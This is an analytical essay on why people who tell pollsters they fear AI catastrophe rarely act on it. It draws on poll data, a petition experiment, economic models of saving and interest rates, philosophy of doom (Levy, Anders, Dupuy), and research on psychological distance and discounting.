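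Local questions about AI get a stronger response. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed building an AI data center in their community, and Gallup found that 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, while 47 percent said the same of Iran, where American forces were at war. These voters may be thinking of electricity bills and noise, so the 30 percent figure does not measure concern about superintelligence.

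Web searches offer a rough check on what people say, because searching is quick and private. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several years of open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People can read about AI risk without searching for those terms, but if most of the 60 percent who told pollsters they were concerned had been looking for a way to act, some sign of it should have appeared in the search data.

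### The petition experiment

The best evidence on the last steps, from intention to action, is an experiment about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people between 10 October and 4 November 2024, with 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They used quotas to match each country's adults by age, gender and region, and registered the design in advance.

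The researchers first asked people what they knew about AI and what they expected from it. Only 24 percent knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though a correct answer could earn them a small payment. Sixty-six percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 24 percent expected it to increase them. Next, about 70 percent of the sample read a short statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group of 3,304 people read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote automation and AI and to protect workers.

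Everyone then answered a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene, and 64 percent of the control group said yes. Next, they could choose an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on Change.org, a public website, or refuse all three. Each petition echoed the matching statement. In the control group, 45 percent said they would sign one, as did almost 43 percent of the whole sample. At the end of the survey, those who had chosen a petition got a link to it, and around 3 percent of the whole sample signed.

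About 4,900 people said they would sign and about 340 did, or one in fourteen. The first section's invented example had three in ten people giving up at each of six steps. The real losses are much less even, since more than nine in ten of the people who meant to sign gave up at that one step.

Some of that loss has nothing to do with AI. The researchers wanted to show the link as soon as people had chosen a petition, but the polling company did not allow it. Respondents saw it only after several more questions, when many were probably ready to stop. They had also been answering anonymously, and the petition was public. To reassure them, the researchers had already put about thirty fake signatures on each petition. People fail to do many things they say they will, and the experiment had no petition on another subject, such as hospital waiting times, to show whether this happens more often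 with AI.

The result is limited as evidence about the Singularity because the petitions were about jobs and automation. One of them asked for more AI, so people who signed that petition were acting on a belief about AI but were not trying to slow anything down. A petition about extinction might have drawn more or fewer signatures. The fieldwork also dates from late 2024, when people had seen much weaker AI than exists now.

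Follow-through differed a good deal between the petitions. The balanced one collected 52 percent of the real signatures, the pessimistic one 36 percent and the optimistic one 12 percent. In the control group, 16 percent of people had chosen the balanced petition, 17 percent the pessimistic and 12 percent the optimistic. If the whole sample chose in roughly those proportions, then about 10 in 100 of the people who picked the balanced petition signed it, compared with 6 in 100 for the pessimistic one and 3 in 100 for the optimistic one. People who looked forward to AI were the least likely to sign the petition they had chosen. They may have expected the good outcome to arrive without their help, or they may have thought their petition would fail. In a later survey, respondents expected the optimistic petition to get far fewer signatures than the other two.

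Three percent can also be a large number of people. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. A legislature would find it hard to ignore a campaign with that many supporters. But these people would first have to see the petition, whereas the experiment delivered it to everyone who had said yes.

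None of the politicians' statements made people more willing to sign, though two of them increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic one, which said AI would destroy jobs, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The balanced one raised the share by 4 points but reduced willingness by 3.5. The optimistic one lowered the share by 2.6 points and willingness by 3.

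Most of the people who lost interest in signing had no settled view of the technology beforehand. The statements also tended to pull people away from their earlier views. Pessimists who read the optimistic statement became less keen on intervention, and optimists who read a gloomier one worried more about jobs. A politician's argument may have made the question look more complicated, which may have made people slower to sign. All of these effects concern stated willingness, because the researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read.

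A couple of months later they went back to 2,991 of the respondents. The statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. About 40 percent said they had read at least one article on automation or AI, and a quarter had looked up a political leader's position. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would in future, but most of them meant talking to family, friends and colleagues. Conversation can matter, since people often join a campaign because a friend asks them. But only about 3 percent signed a petition, so surveys that ask people to report their own activism will make the gap look much smaller than it is.

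Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties say so little about AI. A party that takes up the subject can shift opinion, but it wins no more signatures and may lose some. Senior congressional staff seem to have reached a similar view. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of these staff, 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93 percent expected inflation and the cost of living to be. Voters may therefore wait a long time for politicians to raise the subject, because politicians are waiting for voters to raise it first.

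### Saving

Petitions and votes measure whether people try to change what happens with AI. But people could believe the forecasts, think politics is hopeless, and prepare privately instead. In that case, their beliefs might affect how much they save or spend.

Job loss is the obvious thing to prepare for, but people expect it to happen mainly to others. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in 2025, and 30 percent feared that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports a Gallup poll about technology in general, in which 27 percent of workers worried about their own job, up seven points in a year. So perhaps three workers in ten have a personal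 reason to build up savings.

Workers who worry about losing their jobs to AI do not seem to be building up their savings. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) uses a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household, with waves in December 2024 and December 2025. The proportion of workers who expected to save a lower share of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025. With income, age, recent saving and other characteristics held constant, workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less. Economists would normally predict that people who fear for their jobs save more while they still have a salary.

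The simplest explanation is that many of them had no money to spare. Among all workers in the 2025 wave, 35 percent of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of those who could afford the same. The increase in the chance of expecting to save less was nearly twice as large for people with both worries as for people who were only short of money. Some may have expected to lose their job so soon that they would be living on their savings within the year.

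The finding is harder to interpret because the survey recorded only what workers expected to do, with no later check of their accounts, and counted saving separately from investing. A programmer who responded to the forecasts by moving part of her monthly savings into chip-makers' shares could truthfully say she expected to save less, even though she had prepared more deliberately than most.

Even with perfect records, saving would be a poor test of what people believe about AI, because different expectations call for opposite behaviour. A forty-year-old woman saving for retirement, for example, has no reason to continue if she becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If she thinks AI will make everybody rich, she should also save less, because a thousand dollars will matter much less to her then than it does now. But if she expects AI to take her job while the rest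 of the economy goes on much as before, she should save as much as she can. If she gives some weight to all three possibilities, she might reasonably leave her saving unchanged, and an economist looking at her account could wrongly conclude that she didn't expect AI to affect her.

### Interest rates

Interest rates are a somewhat better test. In standard economic theory, the rate has to be high enough to persuade people to lend money instead of spending it. A simple version of the formula is

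1 + *r* = (1 + *g*) / (*β* × *s*)

where *r* is the yearly interest rate, *g* is how fast people expect their consumption to grow, *β* is how much they value next year compared with this year, and *s* is their chance of being alive to enjoy it. Suppose that *β* is 0.99, growth is 1.8 percent and survival is certain. The rate comes out at 2.8 percent. If people now come to expect a 5 percent chance of extinction in the coming year, *s* falls to 0.95 and the rate rises to about 8 percent. If instead they feel sure of surviving and expect growth of 30 percent, it rises to about 31 percent. Both the doomed and the soon-to-be-rich want to spend now, so a borrower has to offer them more.

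The values for patience and growth come from Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. Maresca, an economist at New York University, builds on a 2024 model by Chow and colleagues, in which people expect AI to bring either explosive growth or catastrophe, and in which long-term interest rates rise as a result. He leaves out the catastrophe and adds a struggle over who will own the AI. When transformative AI arrives in his model, it takes over all human work. Each household then receives a share of the AI workforce that depends on how much capital it holds at that moment:

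household's share of AI labour ∝ (household's capital / average capital)^*λ*

The exponent *λ* sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If *λ* is zero, every household gets the same share. If it is one, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour, and if it is two, the household gets 21 percent more (1.1 squared is 1.21). Maresca thinks the true value may well be above one.

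People in this model save to get ahead of one another, because anyone who falls behind before the AI arrives will stay behind. Since every household does this, nobody gains on anyone else, and they all go without things they would have liked to buy. Expected riches lead to more saving, where the simpler theory predicts less. Interest rates still rise, because owning capital gives a household a claim on the future AI workforce and lending money does not, so lenders want extra interest to compensate. With *λ* at one, Maresca calculates one-year interest rates of 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent when wealth makes no difference to who gets the AI.

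Expecting extinction, riches or a scramble for ownership pushes saving in different directions, but all three expectations push interest rates up. Only the ordinary fear of unemployment lowers rates, because worried workers save more. The interest rate is therefore a clearer signal of what people expect than the amount they save, but it can still mislead. The households behind Maresca's 3 percent figure also expect transformative AI, but they do not expect their wealth to decide how much of it they control. A one-year rate of 3 percent would thus be consistent with people believing the forecasts or never having seen them.

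Long-term interest rates should be a better measure of what investors expect from AI than short-term rates, because they cover the years in which forecasters expect the change. A thirty-year bond is a poor investment for someone who expects either extinction or enormous wealth in ten years. But inflation, government borrowing and war also affect long-term rates, so the effect of expectations about AI is hard to isolate.

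Bond prices also mostly reflect the decisions of people who manage large sums, so they reveal little about the public. Maresca took his arrival dates from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the prediction website Metaculus, and he notes that the average household probably believes something quite different. He suggests that many people do not follow AI closely and expect the economy to carry on as it is.

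## Do people really believe what they say they expect?

Most of the voters who told The Argument's pollsters that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct did not count AI among their top issues. Perhaps they did not believe it. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that a catastrophe is likely without the belief affecting what they do. Philosophers have described several ways this happens, mostly in work on nuclear war, climate change and religious prophecy.

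### Doom as entertainment

In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people enjoy many predictions of doom without believing them. He compares the audience for these predictions to viewers of *Ancient Aliens*, a television series about visitors from space. Some viewers stay sceptical. Others become so absorbed that they might say they believed it, but Levy thinks they are playing make-believe. One sign is that they accept very weak evidence, such as not being able to see offhand how anyone built the pyramids. Another is that they rarely act on their supposed belief beyond posting on social media.

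Levy's main example is December 2012, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended and some people expected the world to end with it. He cites Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World is Coming* (2012), a poll of 16,262 adults in 21 countries. He writes that few of the people who expected the end seem to have lost sleep, made sure to visit their loved ones or taken out large loans they would never have to repay.

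Levy gives no figures for loans or visits, and the poll supports him less than he suggests. He says 8 percent believed in the December date, but the poll found that 10 percent did, and that 8 percent had been feeling anxiety or fear because the world was going to end that year. If most believers had been enjoying a good story, far fewer people should have reported fear. But someone who agrees with one strange statement for fun may agree with the next one too. The interviews took place in March, according to Ipsos' *Mayan Prophecy* (2012), so some believers may have changed their minds by December. Newspapers reported people stockpiling food and weapons, but Scientific American's *The 2012 Apocalypse, or why the world won't end this week* (2012) treated those reports as hysteria.

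Economists ran a better test on a different prophecy. Harold Camping, an American radio broadcaster, used numerology to calculate from the Bible that the rapture would take place on 21 May 2011 (Religioscope, *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs*, 2013). In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered people who expected the world to end that day prizes payable before and after the date, and varied the amounts. A sincere believer should see money due after the end of the world as worthless, however large the sum, while someone who is only playing along should be tempted once the prize is big enough. The participants did not respond to changes in the amounts, and Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the believers' extreme beliefs were sincere.

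Levy accepts that true believers exist but thinks they have always been a tiny minority. Thousands of Americans were associated with the Millerites, who expected the Second Coming in the 1840s, yet he finds only a few, largely anecdotal reports of members abandoning their businesses. He also counts climate scientists who predict catastrophe as true believers. They hold their evidence to a high standard, worry about the future and in some cases decide not to have children. He says little about AI, but he suspects that some people who talk about their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, are enjoying themselves. He thinks it is too soon to judge the experts.

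Checking whether people act on a prophecy is the best test of their sincerity when the prophecy is certain and has a date, as Camping's did. A voter who thinks extinction is likely at some point in the next fifty years would be foolish to take out a loan she could not repay, because the loan would probably come due first. Her ordinary finances are therefore weak evidence of whether she is sincere. Levy's account best fits people who take the subject casually, including those who like films about killer robots and answer pollsters in the same spirit.

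### Anders and the Promethean gap

The philosopher Günther Anders thought that people could fail to take in a danger even when they had overwhelming evidence of it. Anders, a German Jew who fled the Nazis in 1933, was living in the United States when he heard on the radio that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. According to the website Aphelis, he was too stunned to write about it for years. In his first attempt, in the early 1950s, he did little more than admit that he could not imagine what people had made.

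He built a theory on that failure in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), which was not fully translated into English until 2025. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) explains its central idea, the "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who gave people fire. Anders held that human faculties differ in capacity and that some can expand further than others. He thought technology had hugely increased what people can make and do, while their ability to imagine, feel and take responsibility had stayed about the same. He described gaps between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between machines and the human body.

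In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) concluded that "the more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." He argued that imagination and feeling normally hold people back from terrible acts, but not when an act is too large to picture. By his rough numbers, a person can repent of one murder and may be able to imagine ten, but killing a hundred thousand people presents no difficulty at all.

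Anders also blamed the division of labour. People learn that every problem belongs to some group of specialists, and that the bomb belongs to politicians and generals. A citizen first thinks that she is not allowed to meddle, then that she does not have to, and finally that there is no need. Her fear goes away because someone else is dealing with it. Anders argued that nobody is competent to handle the possible end of the world, so everyone has the same right and duty to speak up. *Transcendence of the Negative*, a study of his thinking about apocalypse, says he saw another cause in the idea of progress, because people who expect history to keep improving do not expect it to end.

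*Commandments in the Atomic Age* first appeared in a German newspaper, and Anders later sent it to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission. It tells readers what to think when they wake. The first thought should be "Atom", so that nobody begins the day under the illusion that the world is stable. The second should be that the possible apocalypse is people's own work. Readers must then force their imagination and feelings to stretch until they can grasp what people are able to do, and must learn to regard the distant future as a neighbouring region of the present. (Psychologists now study a related idea, psychological distance, or how far away an event feels.) Anders also wanted his readers to have the courage to be afraid. He thought people were living in an age of inability to fear, and rejected the common claim that it was an age of fear.

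Other exercises concern how people talk about the bomb. He told readers not to call it a means to an end, because it would destroy any end it was meant to serve. He also told them to disrupt any discussion that treats it purely as a matter of tactics, even if others laugh at them. They should never consider the work finished, because people would still know how to build a bomb after the last one had been dismantled. He thought people could hold off the danger only by acts repeated every day.

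Anders offered no evidence that the exercises work, and his theory has trouble explaining why people differ. He said that nobody was immune to the gap, yet he and many others campaigned against nuclear weapons while their neighbours did not. Dawsey, writing in a socialist magazine, objects that blaming a failing shared by all humanity ignores class, profit and who could resist. The gap may explain why the end of the world feels less urgent than the rent, but people can act on a danger without picturing it or feeling its full horror. A town council can require fire doors after reading a table of statistics, without anyone on it imagining the deaths.

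### Dupuy on knowing without believing

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took much from Anders but traced the problem to how people think about time. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper from a 2005 conference, he writes, "We do not believe what we know." He was attacking the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty must not delay affordable measures against grave and irreversible damage to the environment. The principle assumes that uncertainty keeps people from acting. Dupuy thinks uncertainty is mostly an excuse, and that people can be sure a catastrophe is coming and still find it unbelievable.

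Dupuy's best evidence comes from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war between France and Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he was struck by how easily it became part of the real world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Dupuy notes, people said that the worst had become possible, as though it had not been possible the day before. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* adds a harsher case from Primo Levi, who tried to explain why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that things that are not morally possible cannot exist.

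Dupuy traces this disbelief to a theory of time that most people hold without noticing. They think they are free and that the future is therefore open, so there is not yet any fact about what will happen, and nothing to fear. On this view, a catastrophe becomes real only when it occurs, when it is too late to prevent. If people do prevent it, it still seems impossible, and the precautions look like a waste of money.

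However, Dupuy also cites an English researcher who observed that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. This points to a simpler explanation, that people disbelieve in a catastrophe because they see no way out of it. If so, they need a workable plan, which a new theory of time would not give them.

### Jonah's problem

In the Bible, God tells Jonah to announce to the people of Nineveh that God will punish them for their wickedness. Jonah runs away at first, but later proclaims that the city will be overthrown in forty days. The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022), a study of Dupuy's philosophy of time, Dupuy thinks Jonah ran away because he foresaw that his prophecy would prevent what it predicted, making him a false prophet.

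There would be no paradox if Jonah had said that the city would fall unless its people repented, because that conditional warning remains true after they repent. Dupuy agrees that warnings are ordinarily understood this way. Radio traffic reports work similarly, describing jams to persuade drivers to take another road. But he thinks a catastrophe that people regard as avoidable is not credible enough to move them. He also takes up the philosopher Hans Jonas's complaint that it is very unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

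A simple model shows what Jonah was up against. Suppose, hypothetically, that a city has a 50 percent chance of destruction if its prophet announces no danger, and that the more danger he announces, the harder people work to avoid it. If he announces a risk of *p* percent,

actual risk = 50 − 0.49 × *p*

If the prophet announces certain destruction, the real risk falls to 1 percent, and he will almost surely be wrong. If he announces no danger, the real risk is 50 percent. His forecast matches the risk it produces only if he announces about 34 percent. A prophet who cares about his accuracy will announce that figure and leave the city with a one-in-three chance of destruction, while one who cares only about the city will announce certain destruction, at least until people stop listening to him. Dupuy wanted a way to announce the destruction, be believed and still tell the truth.

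### Projected time

Dupuy begins with a story by Anders about Noah, who is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. One day Noah dresses in sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that they are the dead, and when they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy may become false. Noah gets help when he speaks of the flood as something that has already happened instead of something that might.

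Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time "occurring time" and draws it as a tree, so Shores calls it branching time. Each decision leads down one branch or another. Preventing a catastrophe means taking a different branch, and the catastrophe remains something that could have happened. Dupuy worries that people look at the other branches, where everything turns out well, and relax.

In Dupuy's alternative, "projected time", there is only one future, and anything outside it is impossible. The future and the past form a loop, because what people expect affects what they do, and what they do causes the future. The loop closes only if the future they expect is also the one they bring about, which Dupuy calls a fixed point. His example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners used research and consultation to draw up a picture of the future that people would want and find credible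 enough to act on, and those actions helped make it come true.

The method contradicts itself when the predicted future is a catastrophe. If people believe the prediction and act to prevent the catastrophe, it does not happen, so the future they expected differs from the one they caused. Dupuy tries to fix this by adding the words "barring an accident". The fixed future then contains both the avoidance of the catastrophe and, with a very small weight ε, the catastrophe itself. He compares this to a particle in quantum mechanics, which can be in two states at once. He claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it has a probability ε of failing. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe to deter people.

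The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought deterrence worked well partly because of a fear that it might fail in a crisis, and that then "one does not tempt fate". A threat of retaliation may not be believable, since carrying it out would be suicidal, but the mere existence of the weapons can still make leaders cautious.

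Shores reconstructs another version, which Dupuy developed in his books. The prophet chooses a future date and says the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by then, without saying exactly when. For Dupuy, this statement is true on the day the prophet makes it, but if the chosen date arrives and nothing has happened, it becomes false from that day on. On this account, Jonah told the truth when he said Nineveh would be destroyed, even though the city survived.

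### Would a fixed future move anyone?

Shores finds Dupuy's system logically consistent but questions how anyone could live by it. When the date passes safely, people presumably have to fix a new one. After a few rounds, they would have a record of predicted futures that never came, which looks a lot like a tree of branching possibilities. Shores also asks why people who are bound to bring about whatever future they fix on should not simply fix on a good one, as the French planners did.

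Shores sets out a simpler version, a toy model, that avoids some of these difficulties. In it, the catastrophe is certain but has no date, and people can only postpone it. Most people already think about their own deaths this way, and they still look before crossing the road. Shores reports that Dupuy objects to making the catastrophe itself the fixed point, partly because people might conclude that it will come whatever they do, a fatalism that would give them a reason to do nothing. Yet Dupuy takes a position close to the toy model in *The War That Must Not Occur*, his book on nuclear war. He insists that treating the catastrophe as necessary is not fatalism, because people may be able to postpone it for ever. But a catastrophe that is postponed for ever never happens, so it is unclear in what sense it is necessary.

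In the same book, Dupuy defends the remedy by arguing that if a catastrophe is merely possible, it is equally possible that it won't happen, so people will not be motivated enough to delay it. This does not follow, because two outcomes can both be possible while one is far more likely than the other. People also don't need certainty to act. Millions of homeowners insure against fires that will almost certainly never happen, and drivers wear seat belts on trips they expect to survive.

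Announcing a certainty doesn't guarantee a response either. Dupuy recalls that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, nobody seemed to find this extravagant. Yet the nuclear powers kept building weapons through the 1960s, and the war did not come. This is only one case, so it proves little.

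Shores's main objection is political. Dupuy wants people to coordinate their behaviour around a shared picture of the future, but companies that profit from fossil fuels have no reason to join in. Shores repeats a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff about five wealthy men who consulted him on the future of technology and spent much of the time asking how to control their security guards after society collapsed. A citizen who learns that the plan depends on the agreement of such people may well give up. Shores prefers a view based on the work of Gilles Deleuze, in which the future is undecided and rival groups fight over it. He argues that people facing a much stronger opponent need to think the outcome is still open. He offers no more evidence for this than Dupuy does for his own view.

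Another critic, Benoît Pelopidas, thinks that people who see how hard it would be to carry out enlightened doomsaying may just hope for luck. Dupuy concedes that it is "not a blueprint for political action". He also says that a theory of time has to be consistent and useful but need not be true, much as a physicist may choose whichever geometry is most convenient. But a physicist can calculate with a geometry without believing in it, while Dupuy needs people to believe in the catastrophe. If they cannot believe in it on the existing evidence, they will hardly find it easier to believe in a theory of time because doing so would be good for them.

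### Choosing after an AI has made its prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied whether people act differently when they think someone already knows the future. Its 1,305 participants faced a form of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction. In the main version, they could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held one dollar, and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B was full if it had predicted they would take only that box, and empty if it had predicted they would take both.

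Since the contents could no longer change, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. But someone who trusts the prediction may reason that people who take only Box B find it full. That reasoning has the same structure as projected time. The choice cannot cause the earlier prediction, but the participant thinks the prediction would have been different if she were to choose differently. Shores gives his own location as an example. If he were in New York now instead of Ankara, he would also have been near New York a second ago, but being there now would not have caused him to be there then.

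In the first study, 41 percent of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, 45 percent did so with the AI and 15 percent with a random generator, although the AI had not really predicted anything. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. In the third study, participants read about situations such as one where a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would go to other interviews. They gave up the extra benefit in 27 percent of cases when an AI had made the prediction and 11 percent when nobody had. The figure was 37 percent when human experts had made it, so the effect is not limited to AI.

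It is less clear that these people saw the future as fixed. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, someone who treats her choice as a clue to the prediction should take only Box B when

3*p* > 1 + 3(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. In the second study, participants on average thought the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time. At that accuracy, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. People who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took two. Some of them explained that they were trying to do the opposite of what it expected, which is an attempt to escape a prediction.

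In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of them who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 31 percent in the last, twice the share with the random generator in the second study. Some people apparently keep deferring to a predictor after it has been wrong about them several times.

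The experiments support one part of Dupuy's theory, that an announced prediction can change how people reason about a choice they are free to make. They offer much less support for his remedy. Participants who gave up the dollar were mostly trying to match a prediction that would earn them money, much as French firms acted on Massé's plan. Dupuy needs people to work against a prediction of disaster, and a public that acted to match it would let the disaster happen. Each participant also chose alone, with a few dollars at stake, and did not have to persuade anyone else, such as an oil company. Participants' beliefs about free will and determinism had no association with what they chose, so they did not need a new theory of time to act as if the prediction bound them.

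## Does the danger feel too far away?

People who expect a catastrophe may still ignore it because it seems remote. Anders told his readers to treat the distant future as a neighbouring region of the present, and psychologists have since tested similar advice, mostly about climate change. Campaigners like this explanation because it suggests they can prompt action by making the danger feel close. But this approach has a poor record in experiments, and many people who expect advanced AI already expect it soon.

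### Construal level theory

The explanation usually rests on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. In this theory, people picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. For example, a couple planning to move house next year think about a fresh start, but a week before the move they think about boxes and the price of a van.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) lists four dimensions of psychological distance: time, space, social closeness and likelihood. A flood may seem remote because it would come in 2080, hit another country, harm strangers, or is unlikely to happen at all.

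Americans seem to place AI at a social distance. In a spring survey of 1,099 adults by YouGov (2026), 61 percent said AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 percent said it would affect their own life a lot. Forty-six percent expected negative effects on society, while 28 percent expected negative effects on themselves. People also worry more about harms AI already causes than about future catastrophes. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study of more than 10,000 people who were more concerned about job loss, bias and disinformation than about threats to humanity's future. In the YouGov survey, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 18 percent about AI ending the human race.

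Those comparisons fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Deepfakes exist and extinction by AI may never happen, so people may just worry more about what they are surer of. Construal level theory can account for this, because it counts improbability as a kind of distance, but then it adds little to the point that people don't act on what they don't believe. It explains something new only about people who accept that an event is coming but neglect it because it is a long way off in time or place, or likely to happen to somebody else.

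### Discounting the future

Economists describe the effect of time more exactly. Temporal discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. In the standard version, exponential discounting, each year of delay takes off the same proportion. At 5 percent a year, a loss of 100 in twenty years has a present weight of

100 / 1.05^20 ≈ 38

When people choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, their choices often fit a hyperbolic formula better:

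*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *V* is the present weight, *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.25 per year, the same loss in twenty years weighs 100 / (1 + 5), or about 17.

The hyperbolic curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out. A loss of 100 that is one year away weighs 80, compared with 95 under the exponential formula. This can make people break their resolutions. Suppose a woman can prevent a loss of 100 by paying 85 a year before it happens. Ten years before the payment is due, the cost weighs about 24 and the loss about 27, so she intends to pay. When the payment is due, the cost weighs 85 and the loss 80, so she doesn't. With exponential discounting at 5 percent, she would have paid. In the same way, someone could intend for years to do something about AI and keep putting it off.

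Discounting cannot explain much inaction by itself, because the discounted loss is still large. Even a fifty-year delay leaves about 7 percent of its original weight. If the loss is a person's own life and their children's lives, 7 percent of it should be enough reason to give up a free evening if they think that would help.

The formula predicts that people will care more as the expected date comes closer, and surveys and experiments can test this. A loss of 100 has a weight of 17 when it is twenty years away, 29 at ten years and 67 at two. Someone who used to expect the Singularity in twenty years and now expects it in two should therefore give it four times as much weight.

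### Growth and large numbers

People may also think the danger is further off than it is because they misjudge how fast AI will improve. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant proportion. The lake owner in Kurzweil's story went on holiday because of this bias. If something starts at 1 and doubles every year, it grows by 1 in the first year. Someone who expects it to keep growing by 1 a year will predict 11 after ten years, but it will reach 1,024. If trouble starts at 1,000, that person will expect it in 999 years, when it is less than ten years away.

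Many Americans seem to expect even less growth than that. YouGov asked respondents how AI compares with professionals at various kinds of work now, and how it will compare in ten years. Thirty-four percent thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37 percent thought it would be in ten years. For translation, the figure fell from 47 percent to 45. It rose somewhat more for diagnosing illnesses, from 22 to 31, and for driving, from 14 to 22. These figures don't show how much better people think AI is or will be, so they miss some of the progress people expect. But if AI is about level with programmers now, a person who extended its recent progress even in a straight line would hardly expect it to be worse than them in 2036. The many people who expect almost no change do not seem to be picturing growth and underestimating its speed; they do not seem to be picturing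 growth at all.

People can also fail to register the size of a catastrophe. In scope neglect, their concern hardly changes as the number of victims grows. In the best-known study, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. A common explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and base their offer on how that image makes them feel.

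In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that when a risk grows from ten million deaths to a hundred million, nobody becomes ten times as determined to stop it, because no one can feel grief on that scale. He suspected that the problem was worse for extinction, which seems to put people into a different way of thinking. He wrote that people who would never hurt a child hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

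Scope neglect explains why people are not thousands of times more worried about extinction than about a plane crash, but not why voters who think extinction is likely rank it below inflation. An ordinary amount of worry about death would be enough to put it higher, and scope neglect does not remove ordinary concern, since the people in the bird study were still willing to offer $80.

### The evidence from climate change

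*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the research and finds little support for the assumption, held for years by psychologists and campaigners, that people neglect climate change because they think of it as happening later and elsewhere. Most people in opinion polls thought it was happening now and close by. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer did not reliably make people do more.

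The review, which the psychologist Ben Newell describes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, drew on 27 polls from countries including China, the United States, Britain and Australia. As early as 1997, almost half of American respondents thought the climate was already changing. In some studies, the people who thought climate change was affecting distant places were the most willing to support action, perhaps because they felt sorry for those who lived there. The review also covered 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change felt. People who watched videos of damage near home, for instance, had no stronger intentions to help the environment than people who watched videos of distant damage.

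The evidence is mixed. Powdthavee and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that, with some exceptions, people who felt closer to climate change did more about it. But this was a correlation, and joining a campaign may make people feel closer to its subject. They also cite a review's criticism that researchers define and measure distance so inconsistently that general lessons are hard to draw.

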